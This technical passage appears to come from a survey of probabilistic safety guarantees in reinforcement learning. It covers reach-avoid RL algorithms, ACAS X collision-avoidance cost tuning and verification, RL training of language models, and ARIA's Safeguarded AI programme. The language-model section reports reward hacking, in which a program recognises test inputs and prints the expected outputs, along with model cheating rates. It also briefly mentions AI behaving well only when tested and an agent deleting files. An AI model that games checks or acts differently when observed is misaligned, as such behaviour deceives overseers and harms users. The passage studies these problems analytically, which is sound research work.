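First, a limit on expected cost may count the same incident many times. Suppose each step on a marked walkway costs 1. A vehicle that strays onto the walkway in 1% of runs and stays for ten steps has an expected cost of 0.1, as does one that strays in 10% of runs and leaves after one step. The limit treats both vehicles the same, although the second is ten times as likely to stray.

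Second, discounting makes late harm count for less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that when a run can incur the cost only once, a limit on discounted cost is a limit on the probability of harm by a given deadline, averaged over all deadlines, with the weight multiplied by $\gamma$ for each extra step. This is the random deadline from the river example, applied to harm.

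Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the combined effect for runs with steps 0 to $T$. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of one or more, so a limit of $\delta$ on the number also limits the probability to $\delta$. The reverse is false, as the vehicle that stays on the walkway for ten steps shows. With discounting, the corresponding cost limit guarantees only a probability of at most

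$$\delta \cdot \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The humanoid robot in the experiments trained in runs of 500 steps. With runs of that length and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\delta$ is about 30, so a limit meant to keep the risk below 0.01 guarantees only that it stays below about 0.30. Dividing the limit by this factor restores the guarantee but makes the constraint much stricter.

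There is still a practical reason to use costs. When Mestres and colleagues constrained the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse, so they switched to a discounted cost that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead argues for constraining the probability, with bounds and simulations in which doing so gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

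### A lower bound that an agent can learn

Pan and colleagues keep the probability in the constraint but estimate it with a discounted value. The simplest such value, from the river example, uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and never exceeds the reach-avoid probability. But the agent learns nothing from it until a run reaches the goal, so an agent that is also trying to save battery may stay near its starting point.

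They therefore use a different equation, in which low values are good:

$$V(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \min\{g(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V(s')]\}\big\}.$$

The function $g$ is $-M$ at goal states, where $M$ is a positive constant, and positive elsewhere. The function $h$ is $M$ in unsafe states and $-M$ elsewhere. The equation then gives $V = -M$ at a goal and $V = M$ in an unsafe state. Everywhere else, $V$ is the smaller of $g(s)$ and $\gamma$ times the average of the next values. The designer can make $g$ increase with distance from the dock, so that the agent gets some guidance before it first gets there.

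The update is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution for each policy. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever $V(s)$ is negative,

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\text{goal before unsafe}) \ge -\frac{V(s)}{M}.$$

For a finite model, we can prove by contradiction that $-V/M$ never exceeds the true probability. Suppose it did, and take the state where the excess is largest. $V$ is negative there, so $g$ has no effect and $-V/M$ equals $\gamma$ times its average over the next states. The true probability equals its own average over the next states, which is at least $\gamma$ times that average. The excess is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the average excess in the next states, and so at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number.

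The bound can be loose because a crash counts as $M$, not 0. If a single step decided the outcome on the main aisle, the bound would be about 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, even with $\gamma$ close to 1.

### Correcting for long routes

Discounting loosens the bound much more on long routes. Pan and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.999$ and $p = 0.5$ in their experiments. With these values, a route that is certain to succeed but takes 693 steps has a bound just below 0.5, so it fails the test. Economical driving is often slow, so the uncorrected bound tends to reject routes that save battery.

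Adjusting $\gamma$ alone cannot remove this effect. Pan and colleagues instead divide by a compensation factor, the average discount among successful runs, where $T$ is the number of steps to the goal:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^T \mid \text{goal before unsafe}\big].$$

Suppose a route takes 693 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the vehicle otherwise breaks down without hitting anything. The route's discounted value is about 0.45 and its compensation factor is about 0.5, so the corrected estimate is 0.9, which matches the true success probability.

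The agent has to learn the factor from its own successful runs only. After each one, it trains the factor at the states it visited towards $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps that remained. If the learned factor on this route were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the estimated success probability would be 1.0, even though the route fails one time in ten. An exact factor could not cause such an overestimate. Pan and colleagues state that the corrected estimate is not a certified bound.

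Their algorithm, RAPCPO, trains the agent to raise its chance of success in every state, and also to lower its cost in states where the corrected estimate is at least $p$. If the two aims would change the policy in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes from each change the part that works against the other. Because the agent keeps trying to improve its chance of success after reaching $p$, it typically ends up above the threshold. This is more cautious than the original problem requires, since a solution to that problem would accept a lower chance of success, down to $p$, if that reduced the cost.

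Pan and colleagues also prove that, for finite models, the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a policy that is locally optimal for the substitute objective built from the corrected estimate. The proof assumes that the estimates, the policy and the compensation factor change at suitably different speeds. It does not show that the final policy succeeds with probability $p$. The certified bound doesn't show this either, because it holds for the exact solution of the equation and the agent has only a neural network's approximation.

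### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments cover five tasks, none of which involves a warehouse. Three have deterministic dynamics: PointGoal, in which the agent navigates to a target; FixedWing, which involves an aircraft; and a pendulum task. The other two, Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah, use simulated legged robots with 10% random noise in their actions.

Pan and colleagues compared RAPCPO with five other methods. One adds a cost penalty with a fixed weight to the reward. Three are based on constrained MDPs, and the researchers set their cost limit to RAPCPO's average cost. The fifth, RC-PPO, comes from *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It learns a policy that takes a cost budget as input and then searches for a suitable budget, but its theory covers only deterministic environments.

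With equal training, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78.5% of PointGoal runs, compared with 62.3% for RC-PPO. On FixedWing the rates were 88.7% and 74.0%. The paper presents costs only in charts, where RAPCPO has the lowest cost on PointGoal, FixedWing and both noisy tasks, and its success rates match or exceed those of the other methods. On the pendulum it matched RC-PPO and had a lower cost than RESPO, one of the constrained methods, by taking longer and smoother routes.

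Two of the constrained methods, Sauté and CPPO, did badly. They enforce their limits very strictly, which suits a harm that occurs in a few states but not a cost that the agent incurs at every step. Methods that limit the expected cost did much better.

Another test compared the new equation with the simple discounted value. Both used the compensation factor and had the same amount of training.

| Task | Success with the new equation | Success with the simple discounted value |
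|---|---|---|
| Safety HalfCheetah | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety Hopper | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| PointGoal | 78.2% | 45.3% |
| FixedWing | 87.6% | 47.1% |

The simple value is sound in theory but fell short of the required 50% on all four tasks, so the denser guidance from $g$ appears to matter a great deal in practice.

The researchers also varied $p$ on Safety Hopper. At $p = 0$ the robot hardly moved, like the parked vehicle. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it reached the goal often and at moderate cost, and from 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply for little extra success. In these tests $p$ worked more like a setting for the agent's effort than a calibrated probability, so a designer would still have to measure the success rate of the finished policy.

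### A limit at the start or in every state

A success rate over test runs is an average, whereas Pan and colleagues' constraint applies in every state from which some policy can achieve $p$. The difference matters for the vehicle that chooses its route at random. Its chance of success is 0.95 at the start but 0.90 once it has entered the main aisle. If it could still turn back and take the corridor, the constraint would require it to do so, and the battery saving would disappear.

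With a single starting state and an undiscounted constraint, a construction like that of Geibel and Wysotzki turns the success requirement into a limit on an expected total, so the problem can be posed as a constrained MDP. Pan and colleagues say that it cannot, which is right for the usual discounted kind, where the limit is on an average over starting states.

Value iteration depends on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of a best policy is also best for whatever state the agent has reached. This principle can fail when a safety limit is set at the start, as *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) shows with an example published by Haviv in 1996.

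An agent starts in state $i$. With probability 0.5 it goes to a region where, whatever it does, it comes to harm with probability 0.2. Otherwise it goes to state $j$, where it chooses between action $a$, with a risk of 0.05 and a cost of 20, and action $b$, with a risk of 0.10 and a cost of 10. The risk limit is 0.125.

- For an agent that starts in $j$, both actions meet the limit, so it should choose the cheaper action $b$.
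- For an agent that starts in $i$, action $a$ gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, and action $b$ gives 0.15. It has to choose $a$.

The best action in $j$ therefore depends on where the agent started, and a program that solves $j$ first and then works backwards gets the wrong answer for $i$.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, restore a form of the principle by changing the limit as the process unfolds. The unavoidable region accounts for 0.1 of the 0.125. The remaining 0.025 applies to an event of probability 0.5, so the limit in $j$ becomes $0.025/0.5 = 0.05$ and only $a$ is allowed. The risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gives the same value.

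Misra and colleagues reject this solution because they do not want a safety guarantee to depend on earlier outcomes. They argue that once the agent is in $j$, it makes no sense to consider a danger it can no longer meet. They give each state its own penalty for risk, and their method chooses action $b$. But by their own figures, this gives a risk of 0.15 from $i$, which breaks the limit. Their calculation for $i$ compares the limit only with the 0.1 from the unavoidable region, and their calculation for $j$ compares it only with the 0.1 from action $b$. Both checks pass because each considers only part of the risk, as happened with the shield that approved one risky step after another.

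Risk limits in every state can also prevent learning from settling. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) looks for a deterministic policy that is as good as possible in every state while keeping the undiscounted risk in each within a limit. Its example is a corridor with a failure state at the left end, the goal at the right end and two states between them. In the left-hand state, the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7 and the opposite way with probability 0.3. In the right-hand state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the left-hand state. Each step costs 1, so the agent prefers to go left, where the run ends sooner. The risk limit is 0.85.

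Suppose the current policy is to go right, which has a risk of 0.59. Going left once and right from then on has a risk of 0.82, so going left appears to be allowed and the agent switches to it. But going left every time has a risk of 0.89, which breaks the limit, so the agent switches back to going right. Going left then appears to be allowed again, and the policy alternates forever.

Lee and colleagues stop this by having the agent remember failed tests, so an action that has exceeded the limit stays blocked. The rule works if the agent evaluates each policy accurately before changing it. Most learning algorithms don't, so a poor early estimate could permanently block a safe action. Lee and colleagues' full algorithm therefore starts with the risk within one step, which doesn't depend on later choices, and extends the horizon one step at a time.

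A follow-up, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), derives a stable update rule from first principles and proves that it meets some of the requirements, but the rule produces more conservative policies than the earlier algorithm. The paper also proposes a looser, heuristic version that is stable on the corridor example and less conservative than either.

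## Aircraft collision avoidance: a system built on graded costs

Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems also have to balance preventing collisions against limiting warnings, because every warning interrupts the pilots. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if they risk colliding with one. Engineers spent decades writing and refining its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. They assigned different costs to collisions and warnings and used a computer to find the policy with the lowest expected cost.

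The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, is now in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness dates the system's technical standard to 2018 and its European approval to March 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits it alongside three versions of TCAS. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) lists a February 2026 order that covers ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. After a mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new production aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a weaker measure, a committee to develop recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa.

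### States, advisories and costs

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) starts with two aircraft that approach each other head-on without turning. The state consists of their difference in height, their vertical speeds, the time until they pass each other, and the current advisory, including how soon the pilot will respond to it. Dividing the continuous quantities into a grid gives 8.7 million states.

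Once a second, the system either stays silent or gives an advisory. The first advisory can be to climb or to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or end it. The pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds and to a later one after three. When the pilots are not following an advisory, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random.

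A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the head-on model, it occurs when their heights differ by less than 100 feet as they pass.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

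The negative cost is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", though they gave an alert a low cost compared with a near-collision.

Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ seconds left, and let $C(s,a)$ be the immediate cost of action $a$. The calculation starts at the moment of passing, where $J_0$ is 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise, and works backwards:

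$$J_k(s) = \min_a\left[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\right].$$

The model looks at most 40 seconds ahead, so 40 rounds are enough. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system only has to look up the expected cost of each advisory and choose the one with the lowest. In one example, the expected cost is 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advises a descent. The expected cost of giving no alert includes the cost of any later alerts.

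The costs determine how much an alert must reduce risk to be worthwhile. An alert that lasts 20 seconds costs 0.01 and forgoes rewards of 0.002, so it is better than never alerting only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.012.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million head-on encounters with each system.

| Event | Optimised policy | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
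| Near mid-air collisions | 3 | 169 |
| Alerts | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthened advisories | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversed advisories | 9,569 | 197,315 |

The encounters came from the same model that produced the optimised policy, so they favour that policy. The researchers also made close passes unusually common, so these counts don't estimate the risk in real traffic.

### If only collisions counted

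If every cost except the first were 0, $J$ would be the lowest achievable probability of a near-collision, which is $W$ with a deadline. The system would then issue any alert that lowered this probability, however slightly. For example, it would issue an alert that reduced the risk from three in a million to two in a million. Under the published costs, it would not issue that alert, because the alert costs 10,000 times as much as the benefit of 0.000001.

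It could also have a reason to alert pilots long before any danger was clear. In the model, pilots respond sooner and more strongly to a later advisory than to the first, so an early alert prepares them for the next one. Choosing the option with fewer alerts when the risks are equal would hardly help, because the risks are no longer equal if an alert reduces the risk even slightly.

TCAS already alerts pilots often in ordinary traffic. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that more than 80% of its alerts in US monitoring data occur during normal operations. About half occur when aircraft pass with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet and the pilots can see each other.

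Too many alerts can be dangerous. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that pilots may stop complying with them, or that an avoidance manoeuvre may lead to a collision with a third aircraft. Their basic model includes neither effect, so a policy that minimised the collision probability in the model might increase it in reality. The cost of an alert partly makes up for these omissions.

An alert cost of 1 would be too high, because no alert can lower a probability by more than 1. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied this cost from 0 to 1 and plotted safety against alert frequency. A designer can use the curve to find the fewest alerts for a required level of safety, much as the warehouse vehicle minimised its battery use for a required probability of success.

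### Tuning the costs

Holland and colleagues describe nine versions of the ACAS X policy, developed over fifteen months. For each version, the team set the costs, computed the policy, simulated it and compared it with TCAS. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, and they changed the costs where it fell short.

The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Both are reachability probabilities, which the team estimated from millions of simulated encounters. To measure disruption, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from busy areas around US airports.

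The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend. The team raised the cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Later versions replaced many climbs and descents with milder advisories, such as levelling off. The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts.

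Under the original costs, 100 alerts count the same as one near-collision. The team treated the costs as settings and evaluated each version by the events it produced, so they did not have to defend this ratio as a judgement about what a collision is worth.

### Three questions about a finished policy

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked such a policy with probabilistic model checking. Access restrictions kept them from using the current version, so they rebuilt the one from 2011. In their model, the pilot has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory, for an average delay of five seconds. Once they had computed the policy from its costs, they kept it fixed and asked questions in PCTL, the logic with probability thresholds. Each encounter began 40 seconds before the aircraft would pass.

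They first computed the probability of a near-collision, P=?[F *NMAC*]. From the worst starting state, it was 0.000692. Most of these near-collisions happened because the pilot reacted late. Among runs in which the pilot followed every advisory immediately, the highest probability was 0.000000023. In one of the most likely remaining cases, the intruder is climbing and the system advises a descent, but at that moment the intruder's climb starts to slow, so the aircraft stay close together.

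The second figure only approximates the risk with pilots who always respond immediately. Runs without an alert always meet the condition, but a run with two advisories meets it with probability only 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30, so the condition gives too little weight to encounters that need alerts. For near-collisions after two advisories, correcting this would raise the figure by a factor of at most 30, to about 0.0000007, which is still about a thousand times lower than 0.000692.

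The second question concerned silence in the face of danger. von Essen and Giannakopoulou asked how likely the system was to give no advisory in a state where the probability of a near-collision exceeded 0.1:

$$\mathrm{P}_{=?}\big[\mathrm{F}\,(\mathrm{P}_{=1}[\mathrm{X}\ \textit{silent}] \wedge \mathrm{P}_{>0.1}[\mathrm{F}\ \textit{NMAC}])\big],$$

where X means "at the next step". This was certain if both aircraft were level, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of passing. From the starting states, however, the probability was at most 0.3%. The researchers attribute this silence to the costs. If an alert can no longer help enough, the system saves its cost, but the display then reads "clear of conflict", which may mislead the pilots just before a collision.

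The third question was whether the system might end an alert and then issue another, which the researchers call a split advisory. They found split advisories even when the pilot followed every advisory immediately, and suspected that the costs encouraged them. With the published costs, ending an advisory gives a reward of 0.0001 and a new alert costs 0.01, so changing direction this way has a net cost of 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 for a direct reversal. The cost function can't penalise the second alert as a repeat because the state doesn't record the earlier one. A designer could add this information to the state, as the automaton did for the hospital robot, and then penalise split advisories.

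*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) extends this kind of analysis. For every state of its model, it computes the probabilities of specified events and the most likely sequences leading to them.

### How the grid changes the answer

von Essen and Giannakopoulou also tested how much the results depended on the grid. The table gives near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, averaged over starting states that they chose to make collisions likely. They computed the new policy on a finer grid, with costs selected by a search described below. The simulations did not use a grid to represent the aircraft's motion, and their ranges are 95% intervals.

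| Method of checking | 2011 policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 41 values each for height and vertical speeds | 4.85 | 4.19 |
| Grid with 201 heights and 101 values for each speed | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| Simulation | 2.48–2.58 | 2.06–2.16 |

The risk estimated for the 2011 policy on the coarser grid was almost twice the risk found in simulation. Overestimating risk is the safer error, but the researchers caution that a coarse grid is not guaranteed to overestimate it.

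A finer grid can also make the policy itself less safe. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the policy on finer grids with the original costs, it gave fewer alerts but had more near-collisions than the 2011 policy. Its expected cost was lower, so the calculation had worked correctly. On the 41-value grid, the 2011 policy gives an alert in 63% of encounters. Alerts contribute 0.0063 to its expected cost, and near-collisions contribute 0.0005. A policy that alerts in 62% of encounters lowers the alert cost by 0.0001, so it can have up to a fifth more near-collisions and still have a lower total cost.

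The researchers therefore recommend setting targets for the probabilities and frequencies of events and searching for costs that meet them. The search starts with the best policy on each measure and repeatedly tries new costs where a better compromise might still exist. It stops when it has found enough policies that meet the targets or has proved that none can. In the worst case the number of policies to try is exponential, but in their tests little more than 100 were enough. On the finest grid, the new policy had 20% fewer near-collisions than the 2011 policy and gave alerts in 63.1% of encounters, up from 62.5%.

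This approach uses graded costs so that the computer can trade off a slight risk against a disruptive alert, and it uses reachability to test whether the resulting policy does what its designers intended.

### Errors that the model cannot reveal

A policy can pass every check and still be unsafe if the model is wrong. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou changed the grid but used the same aircraft and pilot equations for design and checking, so their analysis could not reveal errors in those equations. Their first question shows how much depends on the pilot's reaction time. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond as the model assumes.

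The intruder may also behave differently. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that existing analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits how far the resulting guarantees apply to real encounters.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested their policies outside the model used to design them. They varied the size of the random accelerations and used a separate encounter model based on nine months of radar data. On the radar-based model, the optimised policy with the original alert cost had fewer near-collisions than TCAS and a similar number of alerts. This is good evidence that the advantage over TCAS does not depend on the exact model, but it does not confirm the absolute probabilities.

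*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) compared ACAS X with TCAS by replaying recorded flights. On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X gave 10,363 advisories and TCAS gave 7,580. The MDP did not represent these approaches, in which aircraft intentionally fly close together, so ACAS X treated many of them as threats. Holland and colleagues describe the solution, a variant called ACAS Xo with a separate cost table for parallel approaches.

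## Advanced AI: pass-or-fail training and proposals for certified safety

ACAS X was derived from a table of graded costs, whereas developers of large language models often use a reward with only two values. The model writes a program or attempts a mathematics problem, and an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the result and 0 if it rejects it. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, lists such "verifiable rewards" among the techniques that have made reinforcement learning central to the later stages of training language models. These rewards correspond to reaching a goal state in the reduction to reachability, but they usually leave out the safety limits.

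### A checker's verdict as a goal state

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The run ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Finished texts are absorbing, and the goal states are the ones that the checker accepts. Without discounting, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Pr{}_\pi(\text{accepted} \mid x)\big],$$

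the probability of reaching an accepted text, averaged over the prompts $x$.

Every token makes the text longer, so the model can never return to a previous state, and the earlier problem of end components, in which it could wait forever, does not arise. The length limit also makes the task finitary, so the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues does not apply. Their sample bound is still too large to be useful, because it grows with the number of states, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{5{,}000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens.

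*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way. The researchers used fixed rules to check answers to mathematics problems and test cases to check programs. They also added a reward for correct format, so the total reward was not purely a probability of success. Their algorithm, GRPO, differs from the formula in two further ways.

It subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of texts has changed. If the starting model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p_0$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward succeeds with probability

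$$p^* = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.2$, this is 0.65 at $\beta = 0.5$ and above 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. A large penalty therefore keeps the best policy's probability well below 1, even if the model could do better.

GRPO also normalises the rewards by sampling a group of answers to each prompt, subtracting the group's average reward, and dividing by the standard deviation. Only the division changes the direction of training. If the success probability on a prompt is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so dividing by it gives such prompts more weight. For large groups, the training then follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$.

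On a single prompt this does not change which policy is best, since both quantities rise together, but across several prompts it can. Suppose one policy succeeds on two prompts with probabilities 0.99 and 0.45, and another succeeds on each with probability 0.73. The second has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.72, but the first has the higher normalised total, 4.41 against 4.10.

Later papers have removed both departures, bringing the objective closer to a plain reachability probability. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the division by the standard deviation because that division weights questions by their difficulty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty for drifting.

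### What acceptance leaves out

The checker's verdict is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs reaches the goal state without solving the problem. If this trick passes with probability 0.99 and an honest attempt passes with probability 0.90, the trick scores higher on the objective. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines reward hacking as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. It remains common in some current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

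David Dalrymple, who designed a British research programme on certified AI, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. However, the proof still applies only to the property that someone specified.

Acceptance also doesn't depend on how the model produced the result. An agent that deletes a colleague's files while writing a working program earns the full reward, because the files are not part of the reward or the goal. Developers train models to avoid harm, but a graded score for harmlessness does not set a limit on the probability of harm.

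*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does impose a safety limit, by treating the writing of an answer as a constrained MDP. A variable added to the state tracks the safety constraint as the text grows, much like the risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The method steers the choice of text without retraining the model, and it aims for safe answers with probability approaching 1. The guarantee covers harm as measured by the method's cost function, so any error in that function also affects the guarantee.

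Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, limit the expected cost of a model's answers and test the trained model against that limit. The designer chooses the largest acceptable probability that the training procedure returns a model above the limit. A model that meets the limit may still give harmful answers, because the limit applies to an average.

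### World model, specification and verifier

A more ambitious proposal puts the safety half first. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce it:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
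- a verifier, which produces a proof or bound that anyone can check

In the simplest case, the world model is an MDP and the specification is a set of unsafe states with a risk limit. The verifier must show that the system's policy stays within that limit.

The definition is broader than this. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts, and so does an estimated bound that becomes correct as the computer spends more time on it. Such an estimate can be too low when the computer stops, as the early values of plain value iteration were.

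Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

They accept that testing can support a quantitative claim. If a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This is optimistic, because the limit at 95% confidence is about three times as high, as with the 100,000 harmless trials discussed earlier. The conditions may also change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars, and the old figure would then no longer apply.

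A world model could include those drivers explicitly. Its predictions would still need evidence, but a reviewer could see the assumption and challenge it.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check an autonomous agent's likely effects and keep the agent within agreed limits. The gatekeeper's main task would be to prove a specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. Frontier models would help write the world model and search for proofs, which a separately verified program would check.

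The plan was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade developers and governments to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

ARIA has since dropped two parts of the plan. In November 2025 it explained that it had stopped the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million, because frontier models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the required abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for applications such as grids and supply chains. According to its *Safeguarded AI* overview, progress had falsified one of the programme's hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

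Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient. It has £59 million in total and runs until the end of 2027. It has moved the £18 million into an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

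Cybersecurity is the first application. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page specifies security-critical software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a partner attacks each finished system to find weaknesses. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

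This work is further from probabilistic reachability than the original plan was. A security proof typically shows that a program never does something, whatever input an attacker sends. That is closer to the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, which allow no exceptions, than to a risk limit of 0.01. A firewall is also much easier to model than a city's electricity supply. If the work succeeded, it would show that AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but not whether anyone can bound the harm from a general-purpose agent.

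The theory strand still covers probabilities. Ammann's thesis describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects at York on stochastic modelling and at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents.

### More states than a computer can list

Value iteration stores a number for every state. Methods that construct guaranteed policies need an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search, so Delgrange considers them impractical for open-ended environments. Even the Pac-Man shield needed a simplified model and a short look-ahead.

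Ammann's reply is to replace the table with a certificate: a compact formula or neural network that is hard to find but much easier to check. For a limit on harm, the certificate can be a function $B$ with three properties. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and in every other state its average after the next step is no higher than its current value. Then

$$\Pr(\text{ever enter an unsafe state from } s) \le B(s).$$

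If we stop each run when it becomes unsafe, the expected value of $B$ never rises above its starting value, $B(s)$. Each run that becomes unsafe stops with $B$ at least 1, so the probability of becoming unsafe is at most $B(s)$. This is the test from optimistic value iteration, extended to models with infinitely many states. Mathematicians call a function like $B$ a supermartingale.

Suppose a robot is $x$ metres from a cliff. At every step it moves one metre away with probability 0.6 and one metre closer with probability 0.4, and there is no limit to how far away it can get. Take $B(x) = (2/3)^x$. At the cliff edge, where $x = 0$, this is 1. Everywhere else, the average after one step is

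$$0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{x+1} + 0.4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{x-1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^x (0.4 + 0.6) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^x.$$

One line of algebra bounds the risk of ever falling for every distance. The risk is at most 0.017 at a distance of 10 metres and at most 0.0003 at 20 metres.

In this example, the formula for $B$ was easy to guess. For a complex system, a program can train a neural network to serve as $B$, and ARIA lists an active project at Birmingham that studies such certificates for temporal logic. Training doesn't prove that the condition holds everywhere, because a network may satisfy it at every sampled state and violate it at others. The verifier has to prove the condition for all states. It can do this without listing them, but the world model still has to describe them all.

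### Errors in the world model

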